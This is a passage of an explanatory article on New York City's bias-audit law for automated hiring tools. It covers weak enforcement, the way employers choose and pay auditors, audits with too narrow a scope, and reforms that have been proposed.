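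The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints route by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP. DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff checked the same material and found at least 17 potential problems. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

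Both sides looked at the same companies, so a difference in the sample can't explain why their findings differ. No court or tribunal has confirmed the 17 possible breaches, and one company could account for several. The test calls are also a reason to doubt that the low number of complaints means employers obey the law. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to route complaints properly, train staff and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools.

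### Who chooses and pays the auditor

New York bars auditors from having a financial stake in the employer or the result of the audit. The employer can still choose and pay the auditor, as companies do with financial auditors, so it can replace a strict one.

The published reports can't show how often this affects results. One auditor awarded "pass" verdicts, including to some tools for which most applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm gave a "fail". The firm may be lenient, or clients that failed may have kept their reports private. The market is also small, with three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, producing 56% of the reports.

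Lam and colleagues, who have carried out New York audits themselves, accept that the audited company may pay for the audit if strong safeguards exist. The possible safeguards they list include a ban on selling other services to the same client, legal liability for false assurance, common criteria and government selection of the auditor. They also want auditors to have standard training and accreditation. AB 1405, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people have a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

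The best evidence that payment matters is a 2013 experiment on pollution auditors in India by Esther Duflo and colleagues, cited by Wright and colleagues. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because several things changed at once, the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. An impact ratio is also easier to recheck than a pollution reading, if the original records survive. But the incentive is the same, and New York has adopted none of the three changes.

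Funding terms can also limit an audit that the audited organisation doesn't control. Galdón-Clavell states that the funding terms restricted the Barcelona audit to bias and fairness, so the auditors noted possible risks to privacy and governance without assessing them. An audit report should state who paid for the audit and what the terms excluded.

Lam and colleagues also distinguish direct assessment, where the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, where the company runs the tests and the auditor checks the evidence. Verification costs less for a large company with its own audit team, but makes it easier for the auditor to approve work without much scrutiny. If the invented lender's vendor had tested its model on the wrong past loans, a careful auditor could find the mistake with either method, but only a direct test would produce the correct figure.

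### Whether narrow audits do more harm than good

New York's law doesn't require employers to prove that their software is free of racial and gender bias, although some news reports described it that way when it took effect. One vendor nevertheless wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and marked every result green.

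Critics argue that such audits can leave people worse informed than no audit would, because a job seeker who sees a green mark may stop asking questions and an employer may stop looking for problems. The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties organisation, calls the audits incomplete evaluations of bias and discrimination, partly because the duty applies only to some kinds of tool. The audits test for differences by sex and race but not by age or disability. Galdón-Clavell points out that they also leave out most of the hiring process. In Barcelona, a bias audit of the ranking alone would have missed the analysts' filters. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime.

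The main defense of a weak duty is that it still creates records and habits that didn't exist before. Wright and colleagues strongly criticize the law's design, but they think it can make employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool at all. One company told them that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City. They also note that the law has created a market for auditors and a chance to try out audit methods.

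The law has led employers to publish records, which made it possible to count the cases of random test data and impossible ratios. But there is very little evidence that it has changed how employers behave, and an employer that abandons a tool may go back to recruiters whose decisions nobody audits. No one has shown that the law has reduced discrimination, and the published ratios can't show it because so many reports are missing.

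The false assurance comes mostly from what companies say about the audits, so regulators could address it without reducing the number of audits. They could forbid employers to describe a ratio as proof of fairness, and require each report to state its data source, missing records and threshold. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file every audit with the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Wright and colleagues propose applying the law to any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. That would remove much of the doubt about which employers must produce a report.

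Neither proposal would broaden the tests themselves. New York would have to require more from auditors to do that, starting with selection rates at the threshold each employer actually uses.
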